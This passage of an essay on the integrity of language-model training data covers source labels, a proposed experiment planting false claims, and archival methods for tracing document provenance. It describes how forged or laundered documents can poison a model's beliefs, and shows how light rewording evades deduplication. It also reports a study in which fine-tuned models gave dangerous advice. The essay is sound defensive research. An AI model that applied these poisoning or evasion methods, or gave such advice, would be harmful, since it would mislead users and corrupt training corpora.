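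| How often the unsourced descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's version for the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When a model has no other evidence, its best policy is to accept the more reliable source's version every time. But this also means that the model almost always accepted the version given by a source that was wrong a quarter of the time. The model only had to recall a chatbot's description, not act on it. When Berglund and colleagues tested whether the model would behave like the chatbot, the early results were inconclusive.

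With the tag experiment in mind, Slocum and colleagues later varied the names in their false documents, but they found no effect. The results are compatible, because a tag in the earlier experiment predicted which definitions would help with other text. In the later one, every document supported the same claim, whatever name it carried, so the names predicted nothing. Still, the later experiment used a chatbot that had already been through ordinary pretraining. If that had taught it to learn less from unknown institutions than from famous ones, the effect was too weak to show up.

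### Training with web addresses

Several groups have since put real addresses on real web pages, mainly to make training cheaper. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, call their method MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the name of its site, such as en.wikipedia.org. The quantity that training reduces becomes

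L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | u, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where u is the site's name. The only difference from ordinary training is that u now helps to predict every token of the document. The model is not trained to predict u itself. For the last 10% of training, the labels disappear, so that the model also works on text without them. This final phase is essential: when the researchers left it out, the average score on ten standard tests, given without labels, was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training.

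With the final phase, a model of 1.6 billion parameters scored 56.7 after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each site's name with a random code that was the same on every page of that site, and the score was again 56.7. The model evidently benefits from being shown which pages belong together, even without the site's name. The researchers suggest that it may learn which groups of pages are useful, or may just organise its knowledge better without judging the groups. Only the first would count as judgement about sources.

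Scrambled labels might also work better against forgers, although Gao and colleagues did not test this. An imitation *Herald* can choose an address similar to the real one, and models often treat similar-looking names alike. With random codes, the two sites' labels would have nothing in common, and the imitator would have to build its own record.

The savings depend on the set-up. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. When 90% of the documents carried their full URLs, with unlabelled ones mixed in throughout, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. This gain appeared only when the test prompts included five worked examples; without them, the two models scored 46.9 and 46.7. The researchers also could not reproduce MeCo's benefit, perhaps because their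 data, model and tests were different.

Labels for quality and topic brought no gain in that study. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that these labels had been too coarse. The table gives the average scores they reported on nine tests after 100 billion tokens of training.

| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
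| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, about 25 levels | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, described freely by a language model | 47.3 |

The fine-grained quality score sped up training about as much as the address did, and using both together added nothing. But the score would be little help against forgeries, because it comes from a program that estimates how educational a page is, and a well-written fake textbook chapter would score highly. The researchers say they still don't clearly understand why such labels work.

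The practice has already spread beyond academic models. For *Step 3.5 Flash*, a large open model, the developers put a line in front of each training document giving its content type, language, domain and source, according to their 2026 report. They too cite efficiency and easier prediction as their reasons.

*MAPLE* is about knowledge that differs from place to place. A model may know when the school year starts in both the United States and Australia, yet give the American answer to everyone. The researchers trained models on news articles labelled with their address, country and continent. They then asked each of 1,700 questions twice, with a different country in the prompt each time, and counted how often the model's preference moved the right way for both countries. At 3 billion parameters, this happened in 24.1% of pairs, against 21.4% for a model trained on the same articles without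 labels. At 1 billion, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%.

The paper describes the benefit as modest but consistent. Most of it came from the web address; country and continent labels added little. Models trained without any news from a continent did worse on that continent's news, even with labels.

### What these gains say about false claims

None of these studies of web addresses planted false claims in the training text. They measured general test scores, training speed, knowledge of local facts, and how well a label in the prompt can steer a model. A model could improve on all of these and still learn false claims from a forged interview as readily as before.

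The nearest measure of judgement is TruthfulQA, a test on popular misconceptions and one of ten that Gao and colleagues used. The MeCo model scored 38.5 and the ordinary one 35.2. But an ordinary model trained on 80 billion more tokens scored 37.8, so most of the gain may not be specific to labels. Popular misconceptions also differ from a planted story in that many reliable texts contradict them.

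In the steering experiments, the MeCo model scored 60.9 on one test of common sense when Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site in front of the questions, and 53.6 when they used the address of the forum 4chan. Made-up addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped on some tests. The model evidently responds to how an address sounds, even if the site doesn't exist. If the same happens in training, a public relations agency could benefit just by registering a name like "Clean Water Forum".

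Slocum and colleagues came closer to testing this with false claims when they put the same meaningless tag in front of every false document. Like Gao and colleagues, they did not train the model to predict the tag. They wanted to stop the model from bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations, and the tag helped. But when asked without the tag, the model believed the claim about as firmly as before. Labelling every false document is therefore not enough to keep the claims out of a model's answers. However, nothing in the training text showed that documents with the tag were wrong.

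### An experiment with four labels

Researchers could test this directly by planting the same false claims under different labels and comparing whether the model treats them as true after training. They could invent a county with two news publishers and spread the publishers' reports through an ordinary web corpus. Other documents would usually confirm one publisher's reports and contradict the other's, giving each publisher's web address a track record for accuracy. The researchers would then add 40 plausible false claims about the county that nothing else in the corpus mentions.

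| Label on the false claim | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The trusted publisher's address | The damage from an honest error, a hacked site or a perfect forgery |
| The untrusted publisher's address | How much protection a bad record gives |
| A lookalike of the trusted address | Whether resemblance is enough to mislead the model |
| No label | How the model treats text of unknown origin |

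The third condition has to use a lookalike label because a perfect forgery would give the model the same tokens as the real label.

The documents' wording would have to stay the same, because publishers also differ in style, and style alone can mislead a classifier, as Verma found with the ISOT dataset. The researchers could train four models and rotate the labels, so that every claim appears once under each label. A fifth model would train on the same text with no labels. This comparison is necessary because a missing label means something different when most other documents have one.

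After training, the researchers would ask each model about the claims without giving any label, as ordinary users would. They should also set tasks that depend on the claims and challenge the model's answers, as Slocum and colleagues did. If B is the share of false claims that a model accepts, two differences matter most:

protection = B(no labels anywhere) − B(untrusted label)

forger's gain = B(lookalike label) − B(no labels anywhere)

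As an invented example, if the model without labels accepts 60% of the claims, and the labelled models accept 35% under the untrusted address and 70% under the lookalike address, then protection is 25 points and the forger's gain is 10. Labelling would have helped against known bad sources but made a good imitation more effective than it is today.

The researchers would also need to include correct claims under the same labels. When nothing else in the corpus is relevant to a claim, a label can only reflect how often its source is right, so the rumour site's label would make the model less likely to accept both its false claims and its correct scoop. In a further version, one document from the trusted publisher could contradict each false claim.

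Such an experiment is within reach of a university laboratory. The *MAPLE* researchers trained each of their 1-billion-parameter models on 41.9 billion tokens in about five days, using one machine with four graphics processors. Five models would take about 25 days. Giving each claim 2,000 documents of 500 tokens would add

40 × 2,000 × 500 = 40 million tokens

or about 0.1% of the corpus. That is the share at which Zhang and colleagues' false comparisons took hold, and a million tokens per claim is the least that Slocum and colleagues typically needed. If the claims take hold at that level, later runs could use fewer documents, as a real forger probably would. A model this small might show only a weak effect, however, so a negative result would need repeating at a larger size.

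### Forged labels and earned ones

The main objection to source labels is that forgers will adapt to them. How easily they can adapt depends on the kind of label. Anyone can type a byline, but the crawler records the address from which it fetched the page, so a forger cannot get the real *Herald*'s address without breaking into its site or taking over its domain. A signature could further authenticate a label.

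The label's format also matters because some formats are easier to forge. MeCo's labels are plain text at the top of the document, so a forger could start a page with a line in the same format that names Wikipedia. The training text would then contain the real address followed by a false one. Fan and colleagues enclose their labels in special markers that they added to the model's vocabulary, which would prevent this forgery if a page's own text cannot produce those markers.

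Laundering is harder to stop because the last label in the chain is real. *Cureus* did publish the sentence about bixonimania, at the journal's true address. If training had taught a model to absorb more from peer-reviewed journals, the label would have strengthened the false claim. The 95% result in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment shows how this could happen even when other evidence contradicts the claim.

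A model can also learn to trust a source that doesn't deserve it, since training has no access to the truth. A source label becomes useful to the model when the texts under it help predict other texts. If twenty sites repeat the same invented phone call, the text on one makes the text on the others easy to predict. On a subject that nobody else covers, those sites could look more reliable than an honest newspaper with an exclusive report. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model in this way.

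Developers could reduce this problem by giving one label to all sites that share an owner or original source. That requires someone to investigate who is behind the sites, as DFRLab and OpenAI did. Developers could also attach an outside reliability rating to each address instead of having the model infer one. A rating would not depend on how often sites agree, but it would be missing for most small sites and would still be wrong for laundered text.

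### Labelling or removal

Developers could also remove suspect documents. The model learns nothing from a removed document but can still learn from a labelled one. For proven forgeries, such as the bixonimania preprints, removal is clearly better unless the developer wants the model to know about the hoax. In that case, an article explaining the hoax would be a safer source.

Removal works less well when the developer only suspects that a text is forged. When forgeries are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier flags mostly genuine documents, so deleting everything it flags would remove a lot of good text. Labelling would keep that text, and the developer could change the label if the suspicion proved wrong, though the change would only affect models trained afterwards.

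State media are another difficult case. RT's articles are authentic, often accurate on routine matters, and the best evidence of what the Russian government wants people to believe. A model trained without them might be worse at recognising the same claims on a laundered page. Labelling the articles as RT's could, in principle, let the model learn that RT made a claim without learning that the claim is true.

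The evidence that labels can keep these apart is weak. Gao and colleagues compared labels with removal, but for general quality, not forged text. A model trained on the best 70% of a larger pool, chosen by a quality classifier, scored 56.0, and the MeCo model scored 56.7. But the same classifier had already filtered the whole pool, which left little for a second round of removal to improve. The researchers say that labelling and selection can be combined and don't claim that labels are generally better.

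*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a study of unwanted behaviour in models, tested instructions that developers add during training and leave out afterwards. An instruction suppressed a bad trait only if it described the trait, for instance by mentioning insecure code. An irrelevant tag had no effect. A scrambled web address may therefore be enough to speed up training but not to limit the effect of false claims, unless the model learns elsewhere what the address means.

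O'Brien, Young and colleagues (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026) tried to teach that meaning in advance. They added a new "quarantine" token to a 120-billion-parameter model and trained it on 300 million tokens of documents that described AI systems misbehaving only when the quarantine token was present. They then trained the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the quarantine token in the prompt. In tests without that token, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the preparatory documents. It still picked up harmless features of the advice, such as writing in German.

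The containment was incomplete, since prompts that merely resembled the training prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour. The results also did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. A plain instruction describing the bad behaviour worked better overall than the special token.

False facts may be harder to contain than bad behaviour. Slocum and colleagues' accurate warning notices did not stop the model from learning plausible false claims as facts. An instruction to pretend that the claims were true did, when followed by training on conversations in which the model pretended. The same instruction worked only partly at the top of ordinary documents. Web pages are ordinary documents, so a "pretend" label on a crawled page would probably give incomplete protection.

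The number of documents a developer misses also matters. If a campaign placed 5,000 documents about one claim in a corpus and the developer removed 90% of them, the remaining 500 would probably be too few to implant the belief, judging by Slocum and colleagues' experiments. If the developer instead labelled the same 90%, the model would still train on all 5,000, and the outcome would depend on how well the label worked. Researchers could compare the two approaches by adding one more model to the four-label experiment, trained after most of the false documents had been removed.

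## What can the methods of archivists and historians add?

Labelling or removing suspect texts depends on first finding out where they came from. Archivists and historians have worked on this problem for centuries. Archivists arrange documents so that their origin stays visible, and historians reconstruct the origin when the record is missing. A data pipeline could take over some of their procedures, but others require judgement or contacting the supposed author.

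### Keeping documents with their neighbours

The basic rule of archival science, the principle of provenance, is to keep together the records that one person or office created and not mix them with other people's records on the same subject. A related rule, original order, is to keep those records in the sequence their creator used. A genuine letter in a company's files is therefore found near the letter it answers and the invoice it mentions, so a forged letter has to be consistent with the records around it, which the forger did not write.

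Scholars took a long time to see the value of sorting sources by origin. Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos, two French historians, give an example in their manual *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898). For two centuries, collectors of Latin inscriptions sorted them by subject, such as religious, military or funerary. They settled on sorting by place only in the nineteenth century. This gave each inscription a single category, where many had fit several subjects, and it grouped inscriptions from the same territory, which help to explain one another.

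The developers of Olmo 3 also sorted by subject, dividing their web pages into 24 topics. A pipeline could also keep the original arrangement by giving each document a site identifier and links to other pages captured from that site. A reviewer who doubted the imitation *Herald*'s interview could then check whether its reporter had written anything before, and whether the paper had followed up the next day on the scandal it reported.

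A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who has held a document and what they did to it. In a pipeline, most of the holders are programs. At each step, the pipeline could log hashes of the text before and after, the program's version and the reason for any change. Kocur (2026) did something close to this in *Wieszcz-XIX* for 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from newspapers and magazines, publishing a list of every file and keeping a ledger of rejected documents with the filter settings that led to each rejection. For 91.3% of the scanned documents, Kocur also kept the text as first downloaded. Rerunning the cleaning program on that text reproduced the cleaned file 99.9% of the time.

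Some corpus builders have discarded evidence of custody. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes deleting ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", catalogue numbers and donors' notes from scanned books. The developers had a good reason, since later additions could teach the model about the years after 1913. But a library's stamp is part of a book's chain of custody, and the developers could have moved it to a separate field excluded from training.

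Even a perfect log covers only the time since the crawler fetched the page, but repeated crawls can reveal some of the page's earlier history. A text must be at least as old as any dated copy of it. Langlois and Seignobos point out that a poem in an eleventh-century manuscript cannot be by Saint Bonaventura, who was born in 1221. Likewise, a text in a crawl from June 2022 existed by then, whatever date its page now shows.

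Catching a backdated page requires the opposite inference, from the absence of earlier copies. Suppose a page is dated 2019 but first turns up in a crawl in 2026, after ten earlier crawls of the same site. If each crawl had a 30% chance of capturing the page, the chance that all ten missed it is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or just under 3%. The true chance may be much higher, because the crawls are not independent. A crawler that finds no link to a page will miss it every time. A late first capture is therefore a reason to look more closely, not a reason to delete the page.

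### A document's usual form

Diplomatics is the study of a document's form, origin and transmission. Skemer (1989) writes in *Diplomatics and Archives* that the French monk Jean Mabillon created it in 1681 to establish whether medieval charters were authentic. Royal and papal offices used set formulas, so a charter that lacks the formulas of its supposed office and period is suspect.

Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, extended the method to modern records in a series of articles that began in 1989. One of them, *Diplomatics*, explains that the early scholars assumed all documents were alike enough to compare with a single ideal form, the most regular and complete one. Duranti (2004) adds that the same concepts can guide the design of digital record systems, so that records have the necessary elements from the start.

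The useful comparison for a web page is with its publisher's own habits, as Kocur's corpus illustrates. Nineteenth-century Polish printers spelled words such as *komisja* ("commission") with either a "j" or a "y". In Lwów, the newspaper *Gazeta Lwowska* used the "j" 5% of the time and *Dziennik Polski* 98%. An article with "j" throughout would be normal in *Dziennik Polski* and very odd in *Gazeta Lwowska*, but comparing it with the city's average would not reveal this. Kocur used the spelling as supporting evidence of a text's date, not to detect imitations.

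A modern publisher's profile could include the pattern of its web addresses, the format of its bylines and dates, its house spelling, and the way it marks corrections. Much of this is in a page's code, so the pipeline has to compare the page with the profile before extracting the text. The comparison would be most useful for articles that other sites attribute to a well-known publisher, like the story about Ukrainian soldiers that *Le Point* never published. The pipeline could also check such an article against pages already captured from the publisher's real site.

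However, a forger can copy a publisher's template, and a genuine newspaper can redesign its site overnight. New and small publishers have too few pages to build a profile from. MacNeil (2004), who assesses diplomatics as a research method, stresses the value of combining several methods, which also applies to checking training corpora.

Duranti also directs InterPARES, a long-running international research project on trustworthy digital records. Its fifth phase runs from 2021 to 2026 and, according to InterPARES, aims to use AI to keep trustworthy public records available and accessible. *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025) lists a further aim, to bring the principles of record-keeping into AI itself, which is closer to the problem of training data.

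### The Donation of Constantine

The most famous document proved false by its own wording is the Donation of Constantine, in which the Roman emperor Constantine gives Pope Sylvester I and his successors control of Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Christopher Coleman, who translated Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (1922), concludes that it was written more than four centuries after the supposed gift, most probably in the papal chancellery between 757 and 767.

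The forgery became widely known in the mid-ninth century as part of a collection of church law, and later compilers copied parts of it into their own collections, including Gratian's *Decretum*. It gained respectability because lawyers found it among genuine rulings, much as readers of *Cureus* found bixonimania among real patients. At least ten popes cited it, and almost everyone accepted it until the fifteenth century.

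In 1440, the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla argued that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery. It lists "satraps" among Constantine's officials, although satraps were Persian governors and no Roman decree mentioned them. The text also ranks Constantinople among the great bishops' seats, but the city was still called Byzantium on the supposed date of the gift, and later in the document Constantine is only planning to build his new capital there.

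Valla looked for outside evidence too. He owned gold coins from Constantine and later emperors, but nobody had ever seen a coin of a pope who ruled the West. Eutropius, a historian who had seen Constantine, didn't mention the gift. The passage in Gratian named a life of Sylvester as its source, so Valla checked that book and found no mention of the gift.

Valla was not neutral, since he worked for a king who was in conflict with the pope over Italian territory, but that does not weaken arguments that any reader could check. Coleman notes that Nicholas of Cusa had doubted the document about seven years earlier and made some of the same points, in some respects better, but Valla's book convinced the world.

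Later scholars dated the forgery more closely from words and phrases typical of eighth-century Italy. Some of this evidence was missing from the text Valla used, because Gratian's version left out long sections. Extraction can remove evidence from a data pipeline in the same way. The work is also slow. *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini* (Fried, 2007), which appeared 567 years after Valla's book, includes an essay by Wolfram Brandes on the satraps.

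Software can run a simple version of Valla's test by searching for words too recent for a document's supposed date. Kocur did this with 298,102 documents, to keep out text written after 1918. The documents were mostly misdated or mislabelled, not forged. A word such as *gestapo*, or a modern copyright notice, was enough to exclude a document. Less certain signs, such as the Polish word for "computer", counted only if the document's spelling also looked modern.

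Even this required a lot of reading by hand. Many of the suspect words on Kocur's first list were older than expected. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and agitators called for a "Polish People's Republic" decades before the communist state of that name. Future dates also caused false alarms, because a newspaper of 1908 could describe a loan that ran until 1968. In one encyclopedia, the scanning software had misread the year 1289 as 1989.

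The audit and related checks excluded 3,733 documents, 418 of them duplicates. The number of documents containing "hitler" fell from 331 to zero. At least 90 later texts remained, including eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. They came from one library's transcriptions, for which Kocur relied on the catalogue because modernised spelling confused the word test. The catalogue gave the period of the original work, not the translation. Before the audit, the cleaning program had removed lines containing 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029, and with them much of the evidence the audit needed.

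A program can also estimate a text's date from its general style, but forgers can defeat that easily. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand passages from books of 1905–1914. An automatic dating program then gave the model's imitations almost the same spread of dates as genuine passages, with a divergence of 0.002, where 0 means identical. The researchers call this a weak test because the program had learned to estimate dates, not to spot imitations. Such estimates are also far too coarse to catch a web page backdated by six months. The dating program in *Chronologic*, for example, learned from targets with a standard deviation of 15 years.

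Anachronism checks are therefore most useful for texts presented as old. A new hoax about a current war has the right date and uses today's vocabulary. Its wording may still hint at its origin, as "Svetofor coalition" did for the International Burke Institute, but an analyst had to notice that phrase and know what it meant.

### Ten reports or one?

Historians divide source criticism into two parts. External criticism establishes who wrote a document, when, where and from what sources. Internal criticism is about what the author meant and whether the author was honest and in a position to know. A document of wholly unknown author, date and place is worth very little as evidence for a fact. Langlois and Seignobos call such a document "good for nothing", which is too harsh for a training corpus because the text can still teach a model grammar.

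A main task of external criticism is to find out which documents depend on others. An independent witness is a source that did not take its report from another source already counted. Suppose twenty manuscripts of a text survive, eighteen with one wording and two with another. If a scribe copied seventeen of the eighteen from the other one, their wording has only one independent witness, even though a majority vote would favour it.

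The difference is enormous when expressed in numbers. Suppose a reader thinks it 10% likely that the water company found too much lead, which is odds of 1 to 9. A local website then reports that it did. If the site is three times as likely to publish this report when the claim is true as when it is false, the report triples the odds, to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. With ten reports, the rule is

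odds afterwards = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀

where each r is how many times likelier that report is if the claim is true, given the reports already counted. For ten independent reports of this quality, the odds grow by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If nine of the ten are copies, each of the nine has an r of 1, because the copyist would have repeated the story whether or not it was true. The odds still only triple.

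Copyists who check a story before repeating it add a little evidence. If each copy had an r of 1.1, the ten reports together would multiply the odds by 3 × 1.1⁹, or about 7.

Deduplication would catch only some of the copies. In the table, the original article has 600 overlapping five-word sequences, and "similarity" means Jaccard similarity. The last column uses Kocur's settings, under which two documents count as duplicates if their similarity is at least 80%.

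| Pages | Similarity to the original | Does deduplication remove them? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 exact copies | 100% | Yes |
| 2 copies with a different header and footer | 570/630 ≈ 90% | Almost certainly |
| 2 copies, each with a different tenth of the words changed | 300/900 ≈ 33% | No |
| 1 complete rewrite that shares 12 sequences | 12/1,188 ≈ 1% | No |
| 1 translation | 0% | No |

Light rewording has such a large effect because each changed word breaks five sequences, so changing every tenth word breaks half of them. Fourteen well-spaced changes in this article would be enough, since they would leave 530 sequences in common and a similarity of 530/670, or 79%.

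The program doesn't compare every pair of documents in full. It condenses each one into 64 numbers, arranged in eight groups of eight, and compares two documents only if all eight numbers in some group match. A single number matches with a probability equal to the similarity J, so the chance that the program compares the pair at all is

1 − (1 − J⁸)⁸

This is 99% at 90% similarity and 77% at 80%, but only about 0.1% at 33%, so lowering the threshold alone would not catch the reworded copies.

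Five of the ten pages survive: one copy of the original wording, the two reworded versions, the rewrite and the translation.

| How someone counts the pages | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages as ten witnesses | 59,049 | 99.98% |
| The five pages left after deduplication | 243 | 96% |
| One original report and its copies | 3 | 25% |

Even after deduplication halves the number of pages, anyone who treats the rest as independent would be almost certain of a claim that should have a probability of 25%. Language models don't calculate this way, but Schuster and colleagues found that repetition does influence them, and a network such as Pravda repeats its claims often.

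Historians find such copies by looking for shared errors. Langlois and Seignobos write that "identity of errors attests community of origin," since several people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. Scholars can use these errors to group copies into families and draw a family tree, called a stemma. They can also use the method to detect when one chronicler has borrowed from another, even if the borrower has rephrased, shortened or expanded the passage.

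The first version of the *Herald*'s story gave nine sampling points when there were nineteen. Suppose a reporter who reads the company's results would make that mistake once in a thousand times, while someone copying the first version would almost always repeat it. Another article is then about a thousand times as likely to say "nine" if it depends on the *Herald*'s story than if its reporter read the results. The correct detail that two points had too much lead isn't evidence of copying, because an honest independent reporter would include it too. Invented details are evidence of copying, as errors are. Nobody could have discovered the word "bixonimania" independently, so every text that contains it got it, directly or indirectly, from Osmanovic Thunström's team.

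A pipeline could group pages about the same event, have a language model list the names, numbers and quotations in each, and then link pages that share rare mistakes or unusual details. Translation and paraphrase usually leave a wrong number unchanged. A careful launderer could hide the connection by correcting the errors, and an editor might do so unintentionally.

Two pages can share an error even if neither copied the other. Both writers may have used the same faulty press release or asked the same chatbot. This makes little difference when counting witnesses, since their agreement still has one source. It is also a mistake to treat very close agreement as especially strong evidence. Marc Bloch, a French medievalist, warned in *The Historian's Craft* that some resemblances support a testimony and others discredit it. Independent observers notice different things, so the most convincing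 accounts agree on a few points and differ elsewhere.

A family tree would also help a pipeline choose which copy to keep. Olmo 3's pipeline keeps the most recently crawled one, which can be an aggregator's uncorrected copy. Keeping the oldest would be no better if the crawler had captured the *Herald*'s page on 4 March, the day before the correction. Langlois and Seignobos reject both rules, because a late copy of a good original is better than an early, faulty one. A developer who wants to keep all n copies could weight each by 1/n in training, so that the family counts about as much as one document.

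Witnesses can also depend on each other without copying. Langlois and Seignobos add that independent authors must belong to different groups and work under different conditions, since people with a common interest may all make the same false claim. The water company's agency and the "Clean Water Forum" could write entirely different papers with no shared errors, and only the payments between them would reveal the connection.

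### Which steps need a person?

| Operation | On billions of pages? | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Logging hashes and changes | Yes | Investigating gaps in the log |
| Comparing dated captures | Yes, where a site has several captures | Looking for innocent reasons for a late capture |
| Comparing a page with its publisher's usual form | Only for publishers with many known genuine pages | Choosing the genuine pages, checking for redesigns |
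| Searching for anachronisms | Yes | Building the word list, reading doubtful cases |
| Linking copies through shared errors | Only within groups of pages on one event | Checking the family tree behind important claims |
| Judging motives, funding and expertise | No | Almost all of it |

A developer would need to group pages before comparing them for shared errors, because two billion pages make about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs, whereas a group of 100 makes only 4,950. Listing the details in every page would still take a lot of computation. It may be feasible, since Yu and colleagues designed a small language model to read and clean web pages, but a developer could start with subjects that forgers are likely to choose.

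People cannot review a crawl page by page. Reviewing two billion pages at one minute each would take about 33 million hours, or 18,500 years of full-time work. Archivists avoid this problem by describing whole collections instead of individual sheets of paper. Similarly, an investigator can study the owner of a network such as Pravda once and apply the finding to all the network's pages.

### Should corpora have curators?

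Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, made the best-known case for running machine-learning datasets more like archives. They contrast the "laissez-faire" collection of whatever is online with an archive's deliberate choices. Their example is WebText, the corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 model. OpenAI collected its 8 million documents by following links from Reddit posts with at least three more upvotes than downvotes, and no curator decided what the corpus was for or what it lacked.

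At the Hoover Archives in California, committees set a mission statement and a more detailed collection policy. Professional curators then appraise each group of sources for its rarity, its future value and the authenticity of its provenance. Later, staff process the individual documents and may discard some. Archivists record the reasons for these decisions. Jo and Gebru wrote that such layers of review were "unheard of" in machine learning.

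Their main concern was fairness, and most of the paper covers consent, inclusion, power and privacy. But the same procedure would also help against fabricated texts. Someone would have to justify adding a source before its pages entered the corpus, and an outsider could later find out who had accepted it and why. Some later corpora have moved in this direction. Examples include Kocur's ledger of rejected documents and Kandpal and colleagues' exclusion of whole sources with doubtful licences.

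Jo and Gebru concede that full-time staff and careful records are expensive on a large scale, and that further studies are needed to show how well archival methods transfer. They suggest that developers share the expense through consortia, as libraries do. A consortium could keep a shared register of investigated websites, since every developer who uses Common Crawl faces the same forgers. But library consortia have been criticised for bureaucracy and delay, and companies may not want to reveal which sources they use.

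A corpus made up entirely of authentic documents can still give a distorted picture, because archives have gaps and biases. Of the text in Kocur's corpus, 78.6% comes from one library in Kraków, so the corpus reflects that library's choices about what to acquire and scan. The Polish National Library's newspapers are all missing, because its server blocked access to the scanned text when Kocur collected the corpus. Some gaps are deliberate. Jo and Gebru mention that Gestapo officers burned their records at the end of the Second World War. They add that archives concentrated on governments and elites until the rise of social history in the 1960s.

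Authentic documents can also contain lies, as the water company's press release did, and checking their custody or form will not reveal them. Langlois and Seignobos describe external criticism as only a preparation for the historian's real work. In their view, even internal criticism yields only probabilities, so historians should attach an estimate of reliability to each statement and keep it there. If a fact has a single witness, they should only attribute it, as in "Thucydides states."

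Langlois and Seignobos complain that historians often argue less about the wars of the Medes, which only Herodotus described, than about the French Revolution, which hundreds of people described in contradictory ways. A subject with a single source looks settled because no other source contradicts it. Data voids, which are topics that few sources cover, mislead chatbots in the same way.

Strict rules about provenance could also exclude people whose lives are poorly documented. A village history site may have no named author, no masthead and few web archive captures, while the International Burke Institute had a street address, a list of experts and a large library. Even in Kocur's fairly well-catalogued corpus, only 84.1% of the scanned text has a statement from the holding library that the work is in the public domain. A developer who required that statement would lose the other 15.9%, though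 almost all of it may be genuine.

Jo and Gebru recommend that communities help document their own material. Mukurtu, a system designed for Indigenous communities, lets people upload records, describe them in their own terms and set rules for access. This produces provenance where official archives have none. Critics of community archives worry that quality falls as the number of contributors grows. A forger could also pose as a community, so someone would still have to verify who the contributors are.

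Historians can also be too suspicious. Langlois and Seignobos mention Jean Hardouin, a French priest who attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks, and scholars who declared genuine documents spurious. Their scheme has separate categories for worthless statements, suspect ones and those of unknown value. A pipeline could likewise label a page without a known author "unknown" rather than "unreliable". The developer could keep the page for what it shows about language and local life, but not rely on its claims until an independent source confirms them.

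## What records of origin can a data pipeline keep?

A developer who marks a page's author as "unknown" can correct this later only if the pipeline has kept the details needed to identify the author. A useful record of a document contains its address, the time of capture, a hash of its content, its publisher, its licence, every change the pipeline made, and links to near-copies. It should also state how the publisher and licence were determined.

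### A sample record

In the invented story about lead in the water, a pipeline that selects the version with the latest crawl date discards the *Herald*'s article and keeps an aggregator's uncorrected copy. With a record like this one, the developer could still find out what happened.

| Field | Sample entry | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Address | coastdigest.example/lead-in-water | A lookalike of a real newspaper's address, or a site that investigators have already exposed |
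| Capture time | 20 April 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | A backdated page, if earlier crawls of the site lack it |
| Hashes | Page as fetched: 9f3a…c2. Extracted text: 41d7…0e | Any change to the text since the capture |
| Publisher and basis | Coast Digest, from the page's footer. Domain registered in January 2026 | A borrowed name, or an "established" outlet that is a few weeks old |
| Named source | *Tarnmouth Herald*, from a line under the headline | An article that the named newspaper never published |
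| Licence and basis | Free to reuse, from the footer. Not confirmed with the *Herald* | Licence laundering |
| Changes | Extractor removed the header, footer and three links | A lost "satire" or "AI-generated" label, or a program's paraphrase |
| Near-copies | The *Herald*'s own page, captured 10 April, about 90% similar. It has "nineteen" where this copy has "nine" | A false byline, or copies that look like separate reports |

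The crawler observed the address and the capture time, and the pipeline computed the hashes and the similarity. The publisher, named source and licence come from the page's text, so whoever made the page could have invented them. An imitation *Herald* would have the right name but the wrong address, and a program can compare the two fields. A signature, such as a Content Credential, would be better evidence of the publisher than the page's footer.

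A pipeline can collect most of these details without extra work. *Common Crawl*, a page in the manual for the data-processing tool Daft, shows that Daft loads each web page's identifier, address and capture date as columns next to the content. A pipeline loses them only if its developer drops the columns. If a full record takes one kilobyte, records for the 2.14 billion pages of the August 2026 crawl would need 2.14 terabytes, about 2% of the size of the crawl's full files.

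Crawl metadata can also be wrong. Common Crawl reports that its metadata files from 2013 to 2024 may give the wrong title for a page because its software used the last title tag in the code instead of the first. A record should therefore include the identifier of the original capture so that someone can go back to it.

Developers can also add outside information about the publisher. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset on the credibility of 2,672 web domains, includes registration dates for 87% of them, along with popularity ranks and the number of claims from each domain that fact-checkers have examined. The dates could help detect networks of new sites, such as Pravda. Only 2.5% of the domains had any fact-checked claims, so having none is almost no evidence that a site is credible.

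Records of each page's address and its near-copies are most useful after someone exposes a forgery. When OpenAI described the International Burke Institute in August 2026, a developer with these records could have found every page from the institute's site and traced reposts on other sites. Developers also need the addresses to clean crawls they have already downloaded. Common Crawl says it cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it filters unwanted addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its index.

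### Pages that change between listing and download

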